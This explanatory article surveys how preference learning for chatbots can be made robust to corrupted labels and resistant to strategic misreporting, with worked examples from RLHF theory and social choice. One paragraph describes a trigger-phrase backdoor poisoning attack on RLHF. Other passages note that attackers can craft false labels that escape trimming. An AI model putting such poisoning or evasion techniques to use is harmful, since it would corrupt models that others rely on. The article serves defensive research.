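# Corruption-robust and incentive-compatible preference learning: two guarantees for an AI trained on many people's judgments

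## What is preference learning, and how can its labels go wrong?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make between alternatives. Chatbot developers rely on it heavily. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the ones people chose. People choose badly for many reasons, some innocent and some not, and researchers have developed two kinds of protection against this. Corruption-robust methods bound the damage that a limited share of bad choices can do. Incentive-compatible methods set up the training so that nobody gains, or gains much, by misreporting which answer they prefer.

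### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps. First, people compare the AI's outputs. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that scores every output, to their comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the rule by which the AI chooses its outputs, until its outputs score well. Anyone who supplies comparisons, paid or not, is a labeler, and each statement that one output is better than another is a preference label.

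OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model, with preference learning. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors and gave them between four and nine answers to rank for each request. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 requests, then used its scores in place of the contractors' judgments to train the policy.

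That substitution makes bad labels a serious problem, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highly, including outputs whose scores are too high by mistake. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Without it, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), the policy exploits the reward model's inaccuracies and degenerates.

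Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and that many products also collect choices from their own users. Users have more reason than professional labelers to care how the product turns out, because the labelers may never use it. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the latest models' preference data comes from people and how much from other AI systems.

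### How a choice becomes a number

To get scores out of choices, the learner needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards a labeler attaches to two outputs, the labeler prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two outputs have equal rewards, a labeler is equally likely to pick either. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability of picking the higher-reward output to about 0.73, a gap of 2 to about 0.88, and a gap of 3 to about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. The model includes some inconsistency even among honest labelers, who pick the output they like less about 27% of the time when the gap is 1.

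The theory usually also assumes that rewards are linear. Each output has a list of d measurable features, φ, and its reward is their weighted sum, r = θ·φ, where θ is the list of weights. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, with weights 2 and 1. Answer A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on brevity, and answer B scores 0.2 and 0.7. A's reward is higher by 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.4 = 1, so the labeler should choose A about 73 times in 100. Real reward models are large neural networks that learn their own features, so a theorem about linear rewards with known features covers something closer to the last layer of such a network than to the whole network.

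The learner estimates θ from the labels. The standard method is the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE), the θ under which the observed labels are most probable. If 73 of 100 labels on a pair of answers favor A over B, the estimated gap in their scores is ln(73/27), or 0.99. Flipping ten of those 73 labels reduces the gap to ln(63/37), or 0.53, and flipping 24 puts B ahead. In the linear model, a false label that lowers the weight on accuracy also lowers the score of every accurate answer, including answers nobody compared. Comparing two outputs that do not differ in some feature gives no information about that feature's weight. Theorists use the word coverage for how well the comparisons in the data inform the learner about the policies it must judge.

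### One true reward, or many

Papers differ on whose reward θ describes. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a single true reward behind all the comparisons, so any label that departs from it is either ordinary Bradley–Terry noise or corruption. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes k labelers, each with their own θ and n comparisons, and computes a separate MLE for each person.

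When labelers have different rewards, the learner needs a stated goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues use social welfare, which is the average, over the k labelers, of the reward each labeler's own θ assigns to the policy's behavior. A policy's suboptimality is how far its social welfare falls below the best achievable. (When all labelers share one reward, suboptimality is the shortfall on that reward.) With linear rewards, maximizing social welfare means scoring outputs by the average of the k weight vectors.

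Fitting a single reward model to everyone's pooled labels does not produce that average, even if everyone is honest. Suppose three labelers compare answers A and B. One favors A by 4, and the other two favor B by 1.5 each. The average gap is +0.33, so A is better for social welfare. But the first labeler chooses A 98% of the time and the others choose it 18% of the time, so A is chosen in 45% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted gap is therefore −0.20, and the pooled reward model scores B higher. Rawat argues more generally that pooled labels yield the output of an implicit aggregation rule, with no neutral "human preference" underneath. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), citing earlier work, identifies the rule as the Borda count, which scores each option by its average rank.

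The example also shows how much the average depends on strength of preference. The learner infers that strength entirely from how consistently someone chooses, so a labeler who always chooses the same way appears to have a strong preference.

So disagreement is not necessarily a fault in the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where one user wants detail, another finds it verbose, and neither is mistaken. But if we assume a single true reward, we treat an honest minority label the same as one entered by accident.

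### Four sources of bad labels

Some labels really do misstate what the labeler prefers, or state nothing at all. What matters for choosing a remedy is what drives them.

The most familiar cause of wrong labels is random error, since labelers misread, tire and overlook things. If these errors were independent and unbiased, they would largely average out with more data, but they are often biased. In an example from Casper and colleagues, type A outputs are worth 1 and type B outputs are worth 10. The labeler always recognizes A's value but recognizes B's only 40% of the time, and otherwise scores B as 0. Most comparisons will therefore favor A, however many the developer collects. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also raises the possibility that one person's labels shift systematically with the conditions they work under.

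Low effort looks similar from outside, but changing how labelers are paid can address its cause. Developers often pay per example, which rewards speed, and Casper and colleagues note that this gives labelers a reason to cut corners. Some knowledge workers have a chatbot do the task. A person may also answer in good faith without having a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is common for the value judgments that matter most. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions, and when they removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect for something many pipelines treat as background noise, though it doesn't show how many of those labelers were lazy and how many had no opinion.

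Hostile labelers want the system to fail or to do harm. Casper and colleagues describe an attack in which a labeler prefers harmful behavior whenever a certain trigger phrase appears and labels normally otherwise, so that the trained model misbehaves when given that phrase. In 2023 they considered it unclear how feasible this was in RLHF, but a similar attack on a related training method had worked with very few examples. Letting anyone submit labels makes the attack easier to attempt.

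The remaining reason labelers misreport is that they have a stake in the trained model. These labelers want the AI to work well by their own standards, and they expect a false label to bring the policy closer to what they want than a true one would. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider labelers who exaggerate to strengthen narratives they favor. An and Du point out that contributors who understand the aggregation rule can shape the outcome by how they label. For example, someone who mildly prefers short answers and expects the developer to average everyone's weights has reason to label as if only brevity mattered.

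Each cause of bad labels has different remedies. Rest and clearer instructions reduce random error, while spot checks and better pay reduce carelessness. Labelers with a stake in the outcome have a motive to lie only where the learning rule rewards lying, so changing the rule can remove that motive entirely. Hostility is the hardest to remedy. A developer can screen labelers or limit their influence, but is unlikely to be able to offer a saboteur a policy that makes honesty worthwhile.

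### Why the label does not reveal the motive

Suppose answer A is accurate and long, answer B is short and vague, and a labeler picks B. The labeler may have misread A, clicked without reading, or wanted to make the assistant worse. They may prefer A here but pick B to exaggerate a general preference for short answers, or they may like B better. The dataset entry is the same in all five cases.

Collecting more labels from the same person may not reveal whether that person is misreporting. In the setup of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a labeler who misreports picks a false weight vector and draws every label from the Bradley–Terry model with those weights. An honest person who truly had those weights would produce labels with the same distribution, so no statistical test on the labels can tell the two apart, at any sample size. A saboteur can label this way too. Even random clicking looks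 the same as honest labels from someone who puts zero weight on every feature and is therefore indifferent to everything.

Agreement rates also can't distinguish noise in the labels from real disagreement between labelers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two labelers with identical tastes would agree that often if each picked the better answer 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6 on every pair. Two perfectly consistent labelers would agree just as often if they were drawn from a population in which 84% hold one view and 16% hold the opposite.

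Estimates of label noise are open to the same doubt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of human comparisons, at 39%, and the noise in other datasets at anywhere from slight to nearly 50%. These figures are good evidence that the labels do not fit a single pattern, but they are weak evidence of how many labels are mistakes and do not show what caused the mistakes.

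More detailed records would help narrow down why a label is wrong. Asking a labeler the same question twice exposes carelessness, and tracking each person's labels exposes habits. Little of this data is public. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found very few open datasets with several labels per item, and one of the two it used did not identify its labelers. Even complete records would mostly separate consistent labelers from inconsistent ones, so they would probably miss a competent liar, who labels consistently.

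### Two questions to ask of a learning rule

A developer who cannot infer labelers' motives from the data can still seek guarantees that do not depend on them. One such guarantee is corruption robustness, which limits the harm that bad labels can do. If at most a fraction ε of the data is arbitrary, the learned policy loses only a bounded amount of performance. This holds whatever the cause of the corruption, and Mandal and colleagues explicitly let ε represent either an attack or noisy human preferences.

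The other question is whether anyone gains by lying. An incentive-compatible method makes honesty each labeler's best choice, or very nearly. In the strongest version, called strategyproofness, this holds whatever the other labelers report. To measure what a person gains by lying, the developer compares the policy that results from their honest labels with the policy that results from their false ones, and judges both by that person's true preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore use tools from mechanism design, the part of economics that devises rules for self-interested participants, whereas work on corruption draws on robust statistics.

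In the earlier example, flipping ten labels cut the estimated gap between two answers from 0.99 to 0.53. A corruption-robust guarantee limits how much worse those ten labels can make the final policy. An incentive guarantee concerns whether the person who flipped them prefers the resulting policy to the one their honest labels would have produced.

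## What does a corruption-robust method guarantee?

The usefulness of a corruption-robust guarantee depends on what counts as bad data and how fast the bound on suboptimality grows with ε, the fraction of the data that may be bad. Researchers define bad data differently, and sometimes use the same name for different definitions.

### Two models of corruption

In the model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each label comes from an honest source G with probability 1 − ε and from an unknown bad source B with probability ε:

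observed label ~ (1 − ε)·G + ε·B.

B can be anything, but which labels come from it is random. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) uses this model. Mandal and colleagues assume a stronger opponent, who reads the whole dataset and then changes the labels, the outputs' features or both in up to a fraction ε of the comparisons. They also call this Huber contamination, which makes their bounds look more comparable than they are with bounds proved under the weaker model.

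In the earlier set of 100 labels, 73 favored answer A. If ε is 0.1, a Huber source that always votes for B replaces about ten labels at random. Some of those already favored B, so about 66 votes for A remain, and the estimated gap falls from 0.99 to 0.65. An attacker who reads the data can flip ten votes from A to B, which leaves 63 votes for A and a gap of 0.53.

The difference grows when the attacker can concentrate on one subject. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons concern drug doses, and ε is 0.01. The attacker can flip all 100, whereas a Huber source would replace about one of them.

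### Fitting a reward to the most plausible labels

Mandal and colleagues study the offline setting, where the learner gets a fixed dataset and cannot ask for more comparisons. Each output is a sequence of H steps, and its reward is linear in d known features. If we treat a chatbot's whole answer as one step, H is 1.

The algorithm first guards against fake features. A label shifts the estimated reward weights θ in proportion to the feature difference between the two outputs, so an attacker can gain a large influence by inventing a comparison with an enormous difference. To prevent this, the algorithm estimates the covariance of the differences with a method that tolerates outliers, and rescales them so that honest differences vary about equally in every direction. It then removes comparisons that increase the spread too much.

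What remains goes into a trimmed maximum-likelihood estimate. An ordinary MLE fits θ to all N labels. The trimmed version also picks which labels to count:

maximize Σ log P_θ(label n) over θ and over S, summing over the comparisons n in S, where S holds (1 − ε)N of them.

Trying every possible S would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It keeps the (1 − ε)N labels most probable under the current θ, then refits θ to those labels. It stops when a round improves the average log-likelihood by less than about ε². The result may be only a local optimum, but the proof covers that case.

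Here is one round on ten invented labels. The only feature is accuracy, and its true weight is 1. Each label records how much more accurate the chosen answer was than the rejected one, so a negative number means the labeler chose the less accurate answer. An attacker flipped the labels at −2 and −3, the two at −1 are honest mistakes, and ε is 0.2. An ordinary MLE on all ten labels gives accuracy a weight of 0.17.

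| Accuracy advantage of the chosen answer | Labels | Probability of each label at weight 0.17 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1 | 0.63 | yes |
| +2 | 2 | 0.59 | yes |
| +1 | 3 | 0.54 | yes |
| −1 | 2 | 0.46 | yes |
| −2 | 1 | 0.41 | no |
| −3 | 1 | 0.37 | no |

Refitting to the eight remaining labels gives 0.98. A second round drops the same two labels, so the procedure stops there. (The published algorithm starts from θ = 0, where every label has probability one half and the first choice of S is arbitrary. Starting from the ordinary MLE avoids that.)

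Trimming removed the attacker's labels only because they were the most surprising ones. Suppose instead that the attacker had flipped the two labels at −1, and that the ones at −2 and −3 were honest mistakes. The data would be identical, so the algorithm would again return 0.98, although the eight honest labels alone give 0.32. Given far more data than this, the theorem limits how far the estimated θ can be from the true one. It does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the bad labels, and an attacker who knows the rule will prefer false labels that are not surprising enough to be trimmed.

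The kept set contains (1 − ε)N labels, at most εN of them corrupt, so at least (1 − 2ε)N are honest. The features are bounded, which limits how hard each corrupt label can pull θ away from its true value. The honest labels pull θ back, and their pull grows with the distance. How fast it grows depends on how much the comparisons vary in that direction. The pulls balance at a distance of roughly ε divided by the coverage, so even a few corrupt labels can move θ a long way in directions where the comparisons barely vary.

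### From an estimated reward to a cautious policy

If the comparisons vary enough in every direction, the estimate is close to the truth, and the algorithm simply hands it to a reinforcement learning method that itself tolerates corrupted data. With patchier data the estimate may be badly wrong in some directions. The algorithm then builds a confidence set, which contains every θ whose average log-likelihood on the data is within a slack ζ of the estimate's:

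ζ = 6εH√d + (2d/N)·log(HN/δ),

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, so corruption leaves a permanent doubt about the reward.

The algorithm handles that doubt pessimistically, by looking for the policy with the best worst case over the set. Suppose the data show that the weight on accuracy is between 1.8 and 2.2, with a best estimate of 2, but the weight on brevity could be anywhere from −1 to 3, with a best estimate of 1. Policy P improves on a reference policy by 0.5 in accuracy, and policy Q improves on it by 0.4 in accuracy and 0.5 in brevity. At the best estimates, Q gains 1.3 and P gains 1.0. In the worst case, Q gains 0.22 and P gains 0.9, so the algorithm chooses P. It measures gains against a reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

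The slack can be so large that the confidence set includes θ = 0, under which people have no preferences. With H = 1, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first term of the slack is 0.6. On pairs with a reward gap of 1, the true θ has an average log-likelihood of about −0.58, compared with −0.69 for θ = 0. The difference is only 0.11, so θ = 0 stays in the set unless ε is below about 0.002. A developer could use a smaller slack, but then the proof would no longer apply.

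### How much can the policy lose?

Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds, each for a different kind of coverage. The bounds below come from their theorems and propositions, because the factors in the paper's introduction and summary table differ somewhat. Õ means "up to constants and logarithmic factors".

| What the data must cover | Bound on suboptimality | Leading power of ε at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
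| Every direction of feature space, to a degree ξ | O( (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ · ε · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))) ) | ε = 0.01 |
| The directions in which the target policy differs from the data, to a degree α | Õ( H²dκ√(αε) ) + Õ( H^(5/4) d^(3/4) (αε)^(1/4) ) | ε^(1/4) = 0.32 |
| The same, plus a limit ν on how far the target policy's average features lean on rare directions | O( νH²d^(3/2)√ε ) + O( κd^(1/4)√(αεH) ) | ε^(1/2) = 0.1 |

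L is the largest size of an output's features. κ measures the difficulty of inferring reward gaps from choices, which increases as choices become nearly certain. Coverage improves as ξ increases and worsens as α and ν increase.

The exponents matter most when a developer tries to clean up the data. To halve the bound, the developer must cut ε to roughly half its value under full coverage, a quarter in the √ε case, and a sixteenth in the ε^(1/4) case. The slowest rate comes partly from the search for the pessimistic policy. If the reinforcement learning routine returns only an estimate of a policy's performance, the algorithm must estimate slopes by randomly perturbing θ. Mandal and colleagues improved the rate to √ε by building a routine that also returns the policy's average features, which give the slope directly.

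The best bound is weaker than its exponent suggests. At ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the factor exp(√log(1/(2δε))) is about 14, which raises 0.01 to 0.14 before any other constant. The theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5ε. With one-step answers and d features of total length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 4/d, because a limited total variation is divided among d directions. So ε can be at most 0.8/d, which is 0.8% for 100 features and about 0.02% for the 4,000 or so in the last layer of a mid-sized language model.

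The bounds also assume enough data that corruption, rather than chance, causes most of the error. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the full-coverage theorem requires about a million comparisons to estimate the reward, and the theorem behind the ε^(1/4) rate requires about 10^16. InstructGPT used rankings for about 33,000 requests. With less data, the bound has an extra term for sampling error. These results show how loss scales with corruption, but they don't give a number a developer could use in a safety case.

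### Private labels and unequal sources

Weng and colleagues get a better rate under the weaker Huber model. They also allow for privacy by having each labeler's device flip the true label with a known probability before sending it, so nobody can be sure what the labeler chose. If a label is sent unflipped with probability q, the learner has to multiply the label it receives by c = 1/(2q − 1) to undo the flips on average. In their experiments, q is about 0.62 and c is about 4.1.

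Their algorithm uses no trimming. It replaces the logarithmic loss of the MLE, which grows without limit as a label becomes more surprising, with a squared loss, which does not. For n comparisons and a finite set Π of candidate policies, suboptimality is at most of order

- K·( c·√(log|Π|/n) + ε ) if the corruption happens before the privacy flips, and
- K·( c·√(log|Π|/n) + c·ε ) if it happens after them,

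where K depends on how well the data cover the target policy and grows exponentially with the range of rewards. An attacker who tampers after the privacy step does more damage because the learner scales up the false labels along with the true ones. Earlier analysis of the same algorithm had given √ε and √(cε). At ε = 0.01 and c = 4.1, the new analysis lowers the corruption terms from 0.1 to 0.01 and from 0.20 to 0.04.

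No algorithm can improve on these rates, apart from their dependence on K. A bad source that supplies 1% of the labels can shift the observed share of votes for A by up to a percentage point, so the learner cannot distinguish between two true shares that differ by less than that, however much data it collects.

The square-loss method reaches a linear rate while needing coverage only of the target policy, but this does not show that it beats trimming, because its proof does not cover an attacker who reads the data first. Weng and colleagues list stronger, adaptive corruption as an open problem for general classes of policies. It is also unknown whether the ordinary logarithmic loss, which most developers use, has any comparable guarantee under Huber corruption.

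All of this treats every label as equally suspect, although a developer usually trusts some sources more than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, let each data point have its own known probability of corruption. For estimating an average of bounded quantities, they show that the best possible squared error is, up to a constant, proportional to the minimum over thresholds t of

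1/(number of points with corruption rate at most t) + t².

The learner can therefore choose a threshold and discard all data with a corruption rate above it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels from vetted labelers with a 1% corruption rate and 100,000 from the public with a 20% rate. The vetted labels alone give 0.0011 and the whole dataset gives 0.04, so the developer should discard 99% of the data. With only 20 vetted labels, the figures are 0.05 and 0.04, so the developer should keep everything. Chaudhuri and colleagues study averages and linear regression, and nobody seems to have extended the result to preference labels, but crowdsourcing is one of the uses they have in mind.

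### Defenses for learners that choose their own comparisons

An online learner collects labels as it trains, so a bad label can also affect which queries it makes next. Weng and colleagues obtain the same dependence on ε in this setting, but their bound replaces the coverage of a fixed dataset with a measure of how hard the policies are to explore.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow an attacker who sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, with at most C flips in K episodes. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in poorly explored directions, where one label would otherwise move the estimate most. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so the attacker cannot influence it. The total loss over all K episodes is at most of order

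(d/κ)·√(K/α) + dC/(κα).

In this formula, κ is a lower limit on how strongly choices respond to rewards, and α is the share of worst outcomes included in the average that the learner optimizes. With α = 1, the learner optimizes the ordinary average, and the loss per episode from corruption is proportional to C/K, the fraction of flipped labels. With α = 0.1, it optimizes the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, and the same flips can cause ten times the loss because an attacker can concentrate them on those outcomes. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently lowered losses compared with an unweighted robust version.

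Yang, Lyu and colleagues take a simpler approach in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*. They ask the same comparison m times and assume that the attacker can change at most C of the answers. Their algorithm adjusts each average upward so that an attacker cannot permanently make a good option look bad. In a grid-world simulation, the defended learner took the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same as a standard learner that nobody attacked. This is weak evidence for the defense, for two reasons. Their settings work out to about 8 trillion answers per comparison, of which the attacker could change about 5 million, or roughly one in 1.6 million. Their figures also don't show how an undefended learner performs under the same attack.

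### What have experiments tested?

Tests on language models mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference labels without fitting a separate reward model first. Plain DPO treats every label as correct. An early remedy was robust DPO, from 2024, which assumes that chance flips each label with the same known probability f. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, it replaces the loss on each comparison with

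[ (1 − f)·(loss as labeled) − f·(loss with the label reversed) ] / (1 − 2f).

With f = 0.2, the given label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label gets −0.33, which on average cancels the effect of the flips. At f = 0.5, the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero.

Preference learning tolerates random noise fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports on a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, with half of its training labels replaced by random ones. It still scored 0.757 on RewardBench and 0.629 on RM-Bench, two tests of how well reward models rank answers. With entirely random labels, the scores were 0.532 and 0.452, around chance. "50% corruption" in an experiment like this is much milder than ε = 0.5 in a theorem, because random labels mostly cancel out, whereas 24 well-chosen flips in 100 were enough to reverse the earlier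 comparison of A and B.

Newer methods assess each comparison separately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is clean, flipped or a tie. In tests on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 5% to 30% of labels randomly swapped, it outperformed every other method tested. The closest was ROPO, which can discard suspect labels but not reverse them.

Some of the protection disappears when the flips follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) made the chance of a flip depend on the length of the answers. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. The paper's own method, which shrinks the influence of fragile comparisons without modeling the noise, declined smoothly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead learns to predict flips from features such as length. In its tests, plain DPO lost performance fastest, and methods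 built for uniform noise held up moderately well. People are plausibly biased toward long answers, so I would give these patterned tests more weight than tests with random flips.

Robust methods can also perform worse than standard ones when the labels are good. In one comparison in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO scored 55.0 without added noise, while Dr. DPO scored 40.0 and the paper's own method 35.3. With low noise the order reversed, and plain DPO scored 45.0, Dr. DPO 54.8 and the paper's method 63.9. A developer who overestimates the noise could therefore lose more performance than it gains by using a robust method.

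*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) derives a limit on how well any method can tell whether a single label was flipped. Even a learner that knows the true rewards, and starts by assuming a flip is as likely as not, is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two answers. That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Identifying every flip among n labels requires gaps larger than about log n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 labels. At that gap, an honest person picks the worse answer about once in 10,000 tries.

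Luo and colleagues' method gives each label a weight between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed). They prove that it recovers the direction of θ even if a fixed share of the labels is wrong. This is consistent with the limit that Weng and colleagues rely on, because Luo and colleagues assume that honest choices become almost perfectly consistent as the data grow, and that the first fit is already close to the right direction. In fine-tuning with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, their method's win rate did not fall as the flips increased, and it exceeded that of plain DPO on the unflipped data. One possible reason is that the unflipped labels also contained mistakes.

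Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use 155,577 naturally messy preferences from users of Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. They learn a weight for each example by measuring how it affects performance on a small trusted dataset. On held-out questions in science, mathematics and coding, this weighting cut the reward model's loss by 15% compared with equal weights. The gain is useful, but it depends on 6,796 trusted comparisons, and the method gives no bound on what an attacker could do.

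None of these language-model experiments tests a defense against an opponent who knows how the defense works, which is the case the theorems address. Mandal and colleagues ran only a preliminary grid-world simulation and left language models to future work.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Every bound in this section measures loss against a single true reward, so a 16% minority who honestly disagree count as 16% corruption, and trimming may discard their labels. The random inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model allows for does not count toward ε, but any departure from the model loosens the bound. Weng and colleagues add a term to their bound for cases where no available policy fits the truth exactly.

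The developer also needs an upper limit on ε. In the example with ten labels, the algorithm gave accuracy a weight of 0.98 when ε was set to 0.2. At 0.1 it would drop only one label and return 0.51, at 0.3 it would return 1.46, and at 0.4 it would discard all the disagreement and return the largest weight allowed. The defenses of Ni and Lai and of Yang and colleagues also need an upper limit on the number of flips. The square-loss method runs without knowing ε, but its bound still contains ε, so a developer who cannot estimate the corruption cannot tell how good the guarantee is. The previous section showed that the labels themselves are a poor guide to the amount of corruption.

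Finally, ε is the fraction of comparisons that are corrupted, not the fraction of people who misreport. If 40 contractors label equal amounts, each supplies 2.5% of the data, so one hostile contractor is enough to exceed an ε of 0.01. On a public platform, a few very active users could do the same. Everyone can also misreport while ε stays well below 1. If all labelers exaggerate a reward gap of 1 into a gap of 2, they choose the better answer 88% of the time instead of 73%, so only about 15% of the labels change. The guarantee then limits the damage to what 15% corruption can do, but it gives labelers no reason to stop exaggerating.

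## How can a learning rule make honest labels the best choice?

To remove a labeler's reason to exaggerate, the developer has to change how the learner turns labels into a policy. Economists have studied the same problem in elections for half a century, and many of their results, including discouraging ones, carry over to preference learning.

### What counts as a lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues treat a learning rule as a function that takes in everyone's labels and returns a policy. Let J_i be the reward that labeler i's true weights θ_i assign to a policy. The rule is strategyproof if, for every labeler i, every false weight vector θ′ and every dataset the other labelers might supply,

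E[ J_i(policy when i labels by θ_i) ] ≥ E[ J_i(policy when i labels by θ′) ].

The expectation averages over the randomness in i's own labels. If the right side never exceeds the left by more than η, the rule is η-strategyproof. The inequality must hold for every dataset from the others, so a labeler does not have to guess how the others will label or whether they are honest.

The definition compares weight vectors, not individual labels. Suppose an honest labeler has a reward gap of 1 between two kinds of answer. Over 100 comparisons they should favor the better kind about 73 times, but by chance they favor it only 65 times, so the estimated gap is 0.62. If they flipped eight labels, the estimate would rise to 0.99, which is closer to the truth, and they would probably like the resulting policy better. Under a definition based on flipped labels, this would be a lie that benefits the labeler.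 Kleine Buening and colleagues wanted to separate noise correction from strategy, so they define a lie as a false weight vector θ′ that generates all of a labeler's labels.

This choice narrows the guarantee to lies that some weight vector could produce. The guarantee doesn't cover a labeler who lies only on requests about one politician, unless the features identify that politician.

### How a false report pays

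The simplest example in the paper has two labelers and two answers, with two features that we call accuracy and brevity here. Labeler 1 cares only about accuracy, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about brevity, with weights (0, 1). Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). The learner knows the reported weights exactly and picks the answer that scores highest under the average of those weights.

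| Labeler 1 reports | Average weights | Score of a | Score of b | Choice | Labeler 1's true reward | Labeler 2's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.375 | a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1), false | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.375 | b | 0.75 | 0 |

Labeler 1 has no view on brevity but pretends to dislike it, which cancels labeler 2's vote for it. Labeler 1 gains 0.25, labeler 2 loses everything, and social welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The labels barely change. When comparing a with b, labeler 1 picks b 56% of the time if honest and 68% if lying.

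MaxMin-RLHF, which chooses the policy that maximizes the least satisfied labeler's reward, can be manipulated in the same way. If labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead, honest reports lead to answer a, which gives both labelers a reward of 0.5. If labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to give them a reward of 0, so the rule switches to b, and labeler 1's true reward rises to 0.75.

One liar can also do far more harm than they gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example, worked out here for eleven labelers. Ten of them put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and answer a is almost perfectly accurate. Answer b has no accuracy, a trace (0.01) of something only the eleventh labeler likes, and a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims a weight of 10 on the third feature, averaging narrowly favors b. The labelers' total reward then drops from about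 10 to 0.01, and the liar gets all of that 0.01. The liar has to claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone's real one, but under the Bradley–Terry model they can do that just by labeling very consistently.

### Why exact strategyproofness is so expensive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof learning rule with k labelers in some cases achieves at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare, even with unlimited data. With 40 labelers, that limit is 2.5%.

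The proof turns an election into a preference learning problem with one request and m possible answers, one for each candidate. Each answer has its own feature, so a weight vector is a list of values for the m answers and can express any ranking of them. A voter's favorite gets a value of 1, their second choice gets slightly less than 1, and everything else gets almost 0. A strategyproof learning rule for these problems would amount to a strategyproof voting rule, and theorems from the 1970s characterize those voting rules.

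Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently showed that if a voting rule involves no chance, is strategyproof and can elect at least three candidates, it must be a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favorite. Suppose there are ten labelers, and the dictator values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99. The other nine value B at 1 and A at 0. The rule picks A, whose average value is 0.1, even though B's is 0.999. The theorem doesn't apply to rules that can only elect two candidates, but these rules are no better in the worst case, because everyone may consider both candidates worthless.

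Randomizing the voting rule does not help much. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply a later theorem of Gibbard's, under which a strategyproof voting rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and "duples", which are rules that choose between two candidates fixed in advance. They then give every labeler a different favorite, worth 1, and the same second choice, worth almost 1. The shared second choice is the best answer, but a dictator never picks it, and a duple can pick it only if it is one of the duple's two candidates. A great many answers could be the shared second choice, and the pairs are fixed before anyone reports, so there is at least one that the lottery almost never selects. When that answer is the shared second choice, average welfare is about 1/k.

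Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that honest reporting and social welfare are in a fundamental trade-off, which is right for the worst case. Their theorem does not show how much welfare a strategyproof rule loses in ordinary cases, and its worst cases rely on labelers being able to rank three or more answers in any order.

### Replacing the average with a median

Some restrictions on preferences make honesty much cheaper. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin published the classic analysis of one of them, in which people choose a single number and each person prefers values closer to their own ideal. Suppose three people want an office at 18, 20 and 23 degrees. The average is 20.3, and the person who wants 23 can raise it to 22.7 by asking for 30. The median is 20 whether they ask for 23 or 30. They can move it only by asking for less than 20, which makes the office colder. (Robust statistics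 uses the median too, since an attacker needs about half the reports to push it arbitrarily far.)

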